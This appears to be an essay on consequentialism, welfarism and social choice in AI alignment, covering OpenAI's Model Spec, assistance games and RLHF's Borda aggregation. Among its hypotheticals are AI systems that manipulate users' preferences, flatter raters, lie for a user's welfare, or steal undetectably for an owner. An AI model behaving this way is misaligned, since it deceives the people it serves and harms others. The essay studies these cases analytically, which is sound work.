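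Sen and Williams contrast this approach with Nozick's, in which each person's rights limit everyone's actions and nobody may trade one right against another. They mention that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised Nozick's ban on trade-offs. They also insist that counting rights as part of outcomes doesn't turn those rights into another version of total utility. Different kinds of rights remain distinct values, and an agent may be unable to rank every combination of them.

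In later work Sen distinguished the end result, or "culmination outcome", from the "comprehensive outcome", which includes the process that led to it. A supporter who wants a candidate to win an election but would hate to see them win by fraud cares about comprehensive outcomes. A system that scores outcomes by total utility minus 2 for each lie also evaluates comprehensive outcomes. It gives 15 to state A, 16 to B if it gets there honestly and 14 to B if it lies, so it will not lie to reach B, just like a system with a constraint against lying. But if a lie would lead to (9, 6, 6), the score is 21 − 2 = 19, which is higher than A's 15, so it lies. It also tells the manager that the phones need repairs, because that one lie subtracts 2 and five lies would subtract 10.

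This approach handles trade-offs well and explains why small gains never justify serious wrongs, but it doesn't give a developer a system that people can rely on never to lie.

The approach also weakens the same-outcome test, which checks for consequentialism by holding the outcome fixed and changing how the agent reaches it. If the outcome includes the lie, reaching B honestly and reaching it by lying are different outcomes. The test still works if outcomes include only later effects, but then Sen's own view fails it. A developer who describes a target as consequentialist therefore has to say whether an outcome includes the acts that produced it.

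### Rewriting every view as consequentialist

Once outcomes include acts, perhaps even a constraint is a kind of value. Sen suggested that an agent may reasonably judge an outcome differently because of their own part in it. Suppose the travel agent assigns a badness of 12 to each lie it tells and 2 to each lie another agent tells. It would refuse to tell one lie to prevent five by others, because those five have a total badness of only 10. It would lie to prevent seven, which total 14. This behavior looks like a constraint with a threshold. To make the agent also refuse to lie now to prevent five later lies of its own, the developer has to give extra weight to a lie told now, so the values must depend on the time as well as the agent.

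There is a general recipe for such translations, which philosophers call consequentialising:

1. Take any moral view and write each act into the description of its outcome.
2. Give a score of 1 to the outcome of every act that the view permits and 0 to the outcome of every act that it forbids.
3. Tell the agent to bring about an outcome with the highest available score.

The agent then does exactly what the original view permits, as long as the view always permits something. But some views allow tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Every outcome then scores 0, so they all tie for the highest score and the recipe permits every option. Campbell Brown used cases like this in "Consequentialize This" (2011) to argue that some views cannot be translated into consequentialism.

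A more important limit appears if everyone has to share one ranking. Let X be the outcome in which the travel agent lies once and the sales agents don't lie, and let Y be the outcome in which the travel agent stays honest and the sales agents tell five lies. The constraint requires the travel agent to choose Y over X. Now suppose a bystander can choose between X and Y by pressing one of two buttons, without lying to anyone. Many people who accept the constraint would let the bystander choose X, because it contains fewer lies. A shared ranking would have to put Y above X for the agent and X above Y for the bystander. It could do this only if pressing a button mattered in itself, and nobody thinks it does.

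So the claim that any view can be rewritten in consequentialist terms is roughly true if values may vary between agents, and false otherwise. The recipe also explains nothing, because it chooses scores to match verdicts already reached. Defenders of consequentialising hope to find independent reasons for the scores, such as the special importance of one's own relationships.

The looser definition would make the division into three claims less useful. On the strict definition, the agent that ranks outcomes by total utility but refuses to lie accepts welfarism and sum-ranking and rejects only consequentialism. On the looser one, it counts as a consequentialist that gives B a lower score when it got there by lying. The utilities are (9, 5, 2) either way, so it now rejects welfarism instead. Every objection about constraints would likewise become an objection to welfarism, and "consequentialism"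 would exclude almost nothing. The division remains useful only if consequentialism requires all agents to share the same ranking of outcomes. Sen's proposal to count rights and processes meets this condition when it gives a lie the same weight whoever tells it.

### The developer's reasons and the model's rules

Sen's definition of consequentialism covers rules and institutions as well as acts, so a consequentialist can recommend rules. The consequentialist constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* treats consequentialism mainly as a standard for what is right, and lets agents decide by rules of thumb and social norms when these reliably lead to better outcomes. It also allows for rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose public acceptance would have the best results. With an AI system, the developer can choose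 rules based on their results, and the model can follow them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has something like this structure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, which determines whether OpenAI's, a developer's or a user's instructions take priority. Models should follow it even where not everyone would approve of the outcome. Users and developers can override most of the Spec but not its hard rules, which mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command.

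In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response provides the plan, while the unapproved one requires a discussion of the ethics first. A model that aimed directly at people's welfare might well refuse, because tobacco harms the people who use it.

Several of OpenAI's reasons for writing rules concern results. Rules make behaviour more predictable, help people tell a bug from an intended feature, and compensate for a model's limited information about a user's situation. But OpenAI also argues that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This objection could be a prediction that such power would have bad effects, or the view that no company is entitled to it. Only the first is a consequentialist reason,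 so we can't tell from the Spec's structure whether OpenAI accepts consequentialism.

The division of labour isn't complete either, because OpenAI wants the goals in the Spec's preamble to settle ambiguities in its rules. Its guidance on side effects also has the model weigh irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises against finishing a task quickly. The Spec makes truthfulness a default that users can override, but only with an explicit instruction. A model that follows the Spec therefore drops honesty when someone with the authority to override that default asks, whereas an agent like Sen's drops it when enough good would come of it, and an agent with an absolute constraint never does.

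Prohibitions have a structural advantage over goals because an agent can usually obey them all by doing nothing. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relied on this by telling the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict. A consequentialist would give inaction no special status, since leaving five customers to be deceived also has an outcome. The same version also says that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in OpenAI's own consumer products, a commitment that inaction cannot satisfy.

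OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to these rules between September 2025 and August 2026, and the newest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five underlying values. One is harm minimisation, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), involves respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This definition combines a constraint with a concern for outcomes. OpenAI still describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, and the new version keeps an updated chain of command.

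The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described an earlier version of the Model Spec as a "deontological chain of command" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar. He complained, however, that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer. Such examples teach a model little about what to do when a rule conflicts with a good outcome.

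The philosopher R. M. Hare wanted people to follow simple principles in daily life and to assess those principles by utilitarian reasoning at calmer moments. Sen and Williams doubted that anyone could keep these two levels of thinking separate. They asked how firmly a person who does both would hold to the principles after coming to see them as mere instruments. If some people assess the principles and others follow them, the result may be what Sen and Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite manages a population that doesn't share its beliefs.

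A developer who writes rules for a model resembles that elite, although OpenAI publishes its rules and many of its reasons. The worry about firmness is harder to dismiss. A capable model can work out that a rule exists for the sake of its results and notice a case in which breaking it would do more good. J. J. C. Smart accused people who stick to the rule in such cases of "rule worship". A developer can answer that the model often misjudges these cases because it has so little information beyond the conversation. That answer will weaken as models improve and have more information about their users. The argument from predictability will stay strong for longer, because people outside the system need to know what it will do, however good its judgement is.

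### An experiment with four constitutions

Writing a rule into a document doesn't make a model follow it, or follow it for the intended reason. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, from June 2026, tested whether training a model on a moral theory gives it a corresponding character. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each: a consequentialist one, a deontological one, one based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and a "subordinate" one that directs the assistant to serve human ends rather than choose its own.

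For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests until they fitted the constitution. The researchers trained the small model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The training data for "broad" versions covered many kinds of harmful request, while the data for "narrow" versions covered only harassment or only illegal activity. The researchers tested the resulting twelve models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Another AI model judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage judged harmful. The last two columns cover subjects that the researchers removed from the narrow training data.

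| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal only | Chemical and biological requests after harassment only | Misinformation requests after illegal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
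| None (helpful only) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

Every constitution made the model far safer, even on subjects it wasn't trained on. The differences between moral theories were smaller and less consistent. After broad training, the consequentialist and deontological models didn't differ significantly. The consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone, but did worse than the deontological and virtue-based models on misinformation after training on illegal activity. These results don't show that consequentialist models are generally safer or more dangerous.

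These scores also could not show which moral claims a model accepts, because all four constitutions recommend refusing such requests. When a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the consequentialist and deontological training answers are both refusals, but the first cites the pain and mistrust that would follow and the second cites the co-worker's inviolable rights.

The researchers looked for a distinctive character by asking the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". This table shows the percentage of the time that two of the groups agreed with the views in question.

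| Model | Agrees with utilitarianism | Agrees with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 61 | 63 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 |
| Consequentialist, illegal only | 75 | 56 |
| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 |
| Deontological, illegal only | 60 | 94 |

None of the training answers resembled these questions in form, so the models had generalised from refusing harmful requests to endorsing abstract views. Broad deontological training left agreement with deontology at 63% and mainly reduced agreement with utilitarianism. After training on illegal activity alone, the deontological model endorsed utilitarian statements about as often as the model without a constitution. The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The original model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue,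 so there was little room for an increase. The broad subordinate model endorsed deference to authority only 33% of the time, mostly because it hedged, and it openly disagreed only 5% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the training evoked distinct ethical personas and not just a generic good assistant. The evidence supports this for what the models say. In one deontological training answer, the rightness of our actions "does not depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes", which is close to some of the test statements. But a model could learn to repeat this vocabulary without learning to refuse a beneficial lie. The researchers also trained only one small model for each condition and tried only two narrow subjects, so some of the differences may not reappear in another training run, let alone in a frontier model.

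The experiment also doesn't isolate consequentialism from welfarism and sum-ranking. Its consequentialist constitution lists pleasure, happiness and preference satisfaction as the things of value, and the matching test measures agreement with utilitarianism. Sen could have rejected the statement about maximising happiness while still judging acts by their outcomes. To find out whether a model has a constraint against lying or a goal of reducing lies, someone would have to give it a choice between telling one lie and allowing five, and vary who would tell the five.

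## Assistants that serve one user

For an assistant that counts only its user's utility, the sum, the product and the minimum rank outcomes alike, because each equals that utility. If u(x) is the user's utility in outcome x, the Pareto principle already implies that

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

A developer who accepts the Pareto principle for one person has therefore already accepted sum-ranking.

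A developer may care whether the assistant did as the user asked even when the user would be equally well off either way, and welfarism still excludes that concern.

### When the user's preferences change

The argument assumes that the user has one utility for each outcome, which is doubtful for someone whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences has to choose between the earlier ones and the later ones.

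Suppose refusing gives the earlier Alice a utility of 9 and the later Alice 2, while an occasional burger gives each of them 5. Refusing has the higher sum (11 to 10), but the burger has the higher product (25 to 18) and the higher minimum (5 to 2). So the choice of social welfare function matters again, as does the problem of putting two sets of utilities on one scale. Rawls's complaint about uncompensated losses is weaker here because the loser and the winner are both Alice, though less so if she has changed a great deal.

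The assistant can also influence what will satisfy Alice. Carroll and colleagues describe a version trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases by giving the user a state at each step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function for each state. The system's actions can change the user's next state. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at 100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him the theories scores a total of 100 over three steps and 200 over four. A recommender that maximizes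 the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step should therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

They compare eight targets for a user like this.

| Target | Whose evaluation counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
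| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user at the present step only | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
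| Privileged reward | One version that the developer selects | The developer has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version that could come about | Often permits only inaction |

They liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward target because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by flattering the rater or hiding information. Relying on the user's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and remain one, even though he then rates each step at −10.

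Under ParetoUD, the system may follow a policy only if every possible version of the user rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among these policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, only leaving him alone qualifies. That seems right, but Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can look desirable in another case with the same utilities. Someone who dreads exercise and would come to love it might rate a fitness coach just as Bob rates the recommender. To allow the coach and forbid the recommender, a developer has to consider how the preferences changed, which the utilities don't show. Doing so departs from welfarism even though only one person is involved.

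The welfarist alternative is to pick the version of the user whose preferences best measure their welfare. Evidence about real choices may not identify that version. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants' moral decisions depended on fewer of the available facts in later sessions. An assistant should probably follow their earlier preferences if they had stopped considering all the facts, but their later ones if they had worked out what they cared about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences also differ in time horizon and level of abstraction, so Alice can want a burger tonight and want to be someone who eats well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that informed preferences can change too, so using them doesn't settle which version to follow.

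### Three meanings of "helpful"

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as different things a system could be aligned with. A developer might call an assistant "helpful" on any of these grounds. An assistant designed to follow Alice's instructions, one designed to satisfy her inferred preferences and one designed to promote her long-run welfare can respond differently when she asks for fast food. The three designs also incorporate different parts of utilitarianism.

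**Following instructions.** This assistant orders the burger if Alice's latest instruction takes priority. Suppose she tells it to book the 9:00 train, and the 9:10 would give her the same utility. The assistant ranks the 9:00 higher because she asked for it, so its target is not welfarist. It may even book the 9:00 when the 9:10 would be better for her. The developer may have chosen this target because people are usually better off with assistants that do as they are told, but that reason doesn't make the target itself welfarist.

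The developer's wording determines whether the target is consequentialist. An assistant that maximises the number of instructions it carries out could ignore one today to carry out five tomorrow, or coax Alice into giving it easy ones. An assistant that must carry out each permitted instruction as it comes does neither. A chain of command may also put a company's instructions ahead of the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret company instructions may conflict with the user's, which would violate the duty of loyalty that agency law imposes on human agents.

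**Satisfying inferred preferences.** The best-known design of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the human's payoff function. The human knows the function, while the robot starts with a probability for each function it might be and updates these probabilities as the two interact.

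The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice would value its plan for her weekend at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −12. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If Alice can veto the plan first, she will stop it in the bad case, which raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot should ask her unless asking would lower her utility by more than 4.8. For the same reason, it has no incentive to stop her switching it off. But if it were certain that she valued the plan at 10, asking would gain nothing. The robot defers because it expects better results from doing so, whereas a constraint would require it to defer however confident it was.

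This combines preference welfarism for one person with consequentialism. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls the robot an assistant because it aims to maximise the human's utility. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. If some of Alice's values have no common scale, there is no true function for the robot to learn. This is a serious objection to the basic model, which assigns no probability to that possibility.

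The game is also hard to play well. Ideally, Alice chooses actions that teach the robot what she wants, and the robot interprets them as lessons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that such strategies still take too long to compute while a robot is assisting someone, and looks for ones that need less computation. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it anything. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version of the game in which the human knows their own preferences and the assistant responds only to the human's action.

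**Promoting long-run welfare.** This assistant may refuse to get Alice the burger, whatever she has asked for or would prefer. If welfare is happiness, the assistant would get her to eat a salad by honest persuasion or by falsely telling her that the burger restaurant has closed, whichever left her happier. The assistance-game robot would also count how much she minds being deceived, but neither design has a constraint against lying. The welfare design also has the problem of adaptive preferences.

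### Robbie and Harriet

All three designs leave out everyone except the user. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that serves only its owner, Harriet. Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes the argument at length. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal from their bank accounts for her. Making her strictly liable would only ensure that Robbie stole undetectably. Even if we could prevent crimes, Robbie would jump queues and find countless other legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, which would become "intolerable when carried out on a large scale". Humans mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles involved or because they lack the ingenuity to find them.

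Russell concludes that a loyal AI is hard to make work unless it also considers other people's preferences. But he thinks nobody would buy a robot that was equally devoted to everyone. He therefore suggests that a robot should have some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what the owner paid, and that society might compensate the owner when the robot helps other people.

Hanson replies that any extra weight on Harriet could again induce Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. A simple queue supports this. Ten people are waiting in front of Harriet, and each takes one minute to serve, so the eleven people wait 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 minutes. If Robbie moves Harriet to the front, her wait falls from 10 minutes to 0 and everyone else's rises by one minute, which leaves the same set of waits. If everyone minds waiting equally and nobody minds being overtaken as such, any impartial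 welfarist rule ranks the two outcomes as equally good, and the slightest extra weight on Harriet makes Robbie move her to the front.

The example is awkward for Russell too. A Robbie that gave everyone equal weight would have no reason to wait its turn either, because the utilities of the other ten contain no information about who was there first.

The size of the extra weight still matters. If Harriet's utility counts for 1.1 times anyone else's, Robbie will impose losses on others of at most 1.1 times her gain, whereas a purely loyal Robbie would impose a loss of any size to benefit her. Hanson's objection shows that partial loyalty leaves some of the problem in place, but it may still remove the worst cases.

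Hanson also says that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and smart robot servants would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do. This is plausible for theft, where the victim's robot has a strong reason to investigate. It is less convincing for losses that are small, legal and spread over many people, since no single robot gains much by preventing them. Hanson also assumes that the robots on guard are about as capable as the one cheating.

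### Other people as weights or as constraints

Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The loyal Robbie is directly but not socially aligned. In their example, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. Direct alignment has failed if this dismays Mark, because the goal left out something he values. If he doesn't care and carries on, the failure is one of social alignment, even though the recommender may be identical.

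A developer who wants social alignment can give other people's utilities some weight. Robbie then maximises w × (Harriet's utility) + (the sum of everyone else's), which raises every question about aggregation again. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports a later reply in which Russell describes a "simple utilitarian AI" that maximises the sum of all human utilities. Russell argues that it would respect the diversity of human values, because it could learn a separate preference model for each person. An action that affected only one community would then reflect that community's preferences. Russell says that anyone who decides between conflicting preferences has to make trade-offs.

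Russell adds that if someone's religion requires them to kill you, your right to life wins "every time", which puts an upper bound on the weight of religious belief. But a bound on weights doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose a life is worth 1,000 and nobody's religious wish can count for more than 1. Then 1,001 believers whose wishes each count for 1 outweigh the victim. For the right to win every time, it has to take priority over the sum, and a Robbie that followed this rule would no longer be a simple utilitarian.

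Adding up people's payoffs also gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person could steer the robot by pretending to want something else, but would first have to choose an option that is worse for them. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues shows that people's choices reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they have to earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. This result is less reassuring for a robot that does nearly everything than for one that helps after people have done much of the work.

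The alternative is to let Robbie serve only Harriet but forbid certain ways of doing so. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents will become increasingly able to act in ways that would be illegal for a human. They propose, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, that agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the person they work for. *AI Agents and the Law* similarly concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal except where loyalty would break the law. Applying such a rule does not require comparing Harriet's gain with a stranger's loss. If the rule holds no matter how much good breaking it would do, it is incompatible with consequentialism.

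The table compares four versions of Robbie. In the theft, Harriet gains 4 and a richer stranger loses 3. In the queue, she gains 10 and ten people lose 1 each. In the last case, Harriet would lose 1 and a hurried stranger would gain 5 if the stranger went first.

| Robbie's target | Undetected theft | Jumping the queue | Letting the stranger go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet's utility only | steals | jumps | refuses |
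| Everyone's utility, equal weights | steals | indifferent | agrees |
| Everyone's utility, Harriet's counted three times | steals | jumps | agrees |
| Harriet's utility only, within the law | refuses | jumps | refuses |

The law-following Robbie is the only one that doesn't steal. But following the law doesn't rule out the lawful harms that worried Russell, and this Robbie never helps a stranger if doing so would leave Harriet worse off, unless the law requires it. A developer could add rules against queue-jumping and other loopholes, but a sufficiently ingenious Robbie will probably find some that nobody listed. Combining a few firm constraints with some weight on other people's utilities would cover more cases than either approach alone, but the developer would have to defend both the constraints and the weights.

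Korinek and Balwit observe that a social welfare function can include deontological concerns by giving violations a negative weight, but that it is hard to say what the weight should be. They also doubt that society has a complete ranking of outcomes. In practice, they want socially aligned systems to respect the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. Rights are one common way to record such agreement, and they leave people free to choose where there is none. This standard doesn't require Robbie to add up anyone's utilities. It also allows some harm to others. For example, two competing companies may each use an AI system that takes customers from the other, because society generally accepts lawful competition.

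### Counting the model as a second party

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies aggregation to a conversation between one user and one model, which it treats as a game. If the user asks a vague question and the model answers it directly, each gets a payoff of 1. If the user gives more detail and the model adds a useful follow-up question to its answer, each gets 3. *GTAlign* trains the model with a reward of √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's.

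This reward aggregates without summing. Zhu and colleagues place it in a family of rules with a parameter ρ,

W = (½U^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which gives the average at ρ = 1, approaches √(U × L) as ρ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity. They chose the square root of the product because it is zero whenever either side gets nothing, and because it favours improvements for the side that is doing worse. Suppose one answer gives the user 0.9 and the model 0.4, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.65. The average favours the first, by 0.65 to 0.625. The GTAlign reward favours the second, by about 0.62 to 0.60, although it is much worse for the user.

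Zhu and colleagues do not apply the rule consistently. During training, they instruct the model to choose the strategy with the highest sum of the two payoffs. In this example, the model's reasoning would lead it to the first answer, but the reward would be higher for the second.

The word "welfare" is also misleading here. L, the model's payoff, scores answer quality (40%), suitable length (20%) and proper presentation of the game-theoretic reasoning (40%), so it doesn't measure how well things go for the model. It can also represent the provider's interests. Under a flat subscription, long answers cost the company money, and the researchers can subtract this cost from the model's payoff. If users pay by the token (roughly a fragment of a word), the researchers can subtract the cost from the user's payoff instead. This could make a model switch from asking a clarifying question to answering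 directly. An assistant trained this way serves its user and, to some extent, the company that runs it.

Even U covers more than the user's preferences. When a request is harmful, U rises if the model refuses or redirects the conversation to something safer, which a user seeking help with a crime is unlikely to prefer. U therefore includes other people's safety as part of the user's welfare. In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, GTAlign raised the combined welfare score by 7.2% over the baselines on familiar kinds of task, and user satisfaction by 11.3%. Answer quality counts towards both U and L, so some of the gain in the combined score may simply reflect better answers.

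### One model for many single users

An assistant that cares only about the person it is talking to can still treat some users better than others. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study tools that narrow a list of options before the user picks one. In their example, a driver likes route 1 best but mistakenly prefers route 2 10% of the time, so without help she takes route 1 only 90% of the time. If a navigation app shows her only routes 1 and 3, she always takes route 1.

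Now suppose 99% of drivers are like her. The other 1% like route 2 best, mistakenly prefer route 3 10% of the time, and always rank route 1 last. A driver's favourite route is worth 1 to them and the others are worth 0. The last column weights each group by its size.

| Routes the app shows | The 99% | The 1% | Total welfare per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
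| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.901 |
| 1 and 2, but 1 and 3 on a random 5% of occasions | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Showing routes 1 and 3 produces the most total welfare, but the minority does no better with the app than without it. Song and colleagues contrast total welfare with uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the tool than they would alone. Of the menus in the table, only the randomised one achieves this. Song and colleagues prove more generally that some randomness can make uplift possible where a more accurate tool fails. In this example, protecting 1% of drivers takes away nearly all of the gain for the other 99%. The loss was much smaller in their simulation, where requiring uplift lowered the best achievable welfare from 0.989 to 0.954 at most.

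Uplift avoids interpersonal comparisons because it compares each user only with how they would have done alone. Adding up total welfare requires such comparisons. Song and colleagues make them by assuming that everyone values their favourite option equally, their second choice equally, and so on, though they acknowledge that some people are pickier than others. But uplift is not a welfarist standard. Two apps could give their users exactly the same utilities, and one could fail because some of its users would have done better without it.

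Song and colleagues also tested the two goals on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They considered five kinds and looked for the best menu of three, scoring each person's favourite as 4 points, the next as 3, and so on down to 0. They added random errors to people's choices to represent users who don't always recognise what they like. At most levels of user accuracy, the menu with the highest total welfare benefited substantially fewer people than the menu designed to benefit as many as possible. A menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. As people became better at choosing for themselves, every menu eventually helped a smaller share of them.

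Perfect personalisation would remove the conflict, because each driver could have a different menu. A company that gives everyone the same model with the same default behaviour has to choose which users to favour, even before it trains the model on their pooled feedback.

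## Models trained on many people's judgments

Companies usually train a model on pooled feedback with RLHF. They collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to produce responses that score well. In the second step, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises towards 1 as r(y) increases relative to r(y′). The third step also penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

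The second step gives each response one score, regardless of who rates it. If half the raters firmly prefer y and half firmly prefer y′, the fit is the same as if every rater had chosen between them at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really disagree, fitting a reward aggregates their preferences, although it looks like ordinary statistics.

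Many researchers judge this aggregation by the sum of utilities. *The Sign Estimator* does so, and the subtitle of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". But RLHF doesn't add up utilities, even with perfect data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but a few never find out how they could afford college.

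### The Borda rule inside the reward model

If developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, the fitted reward ranks responses by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

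The key step of the proof looks at the best fit, where a small change to any one score no longer improves it. For each response y, this requires that

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z),

where both averages are over randomly drawn alternatives z, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is a function of r(y) that always increases, and it is the same function for every response because they all face the same pool of alternatives. (If the draw produces y itself, it counts as a tie.) So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

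Borda scores are also sums of a kind. If people choose without error, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. If one person ranks a response last because it is slightly dull, and another ranks it last because they would lose their savings by following it, it gets the same percentile from both.

This has some advantages. Nobody has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and a utility monster gets no more influence than anyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Those assumptions may fairly describe disagreement over which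 of two summaries reads better, but they don't fit the Pell Grant case, where one kind of response matters enormously to a few people.

### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Response y | Response y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of 40 people | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 40 | 70 |

The total is much higher for y′. But if nobody makes a mistake, y wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward for y is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The third step of RLHF can enlarge this lead. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and the penalty's coefficient is 1, the model ends up giving y 60% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, it gives y about 98% of the time.

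No analysis of these comparisons alone can show which response has the higher total. If the forty rated y′ at 0.15 instead of 1.0, every comparison would come out the same, but the totals would be 40 for y and 36 for y′. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

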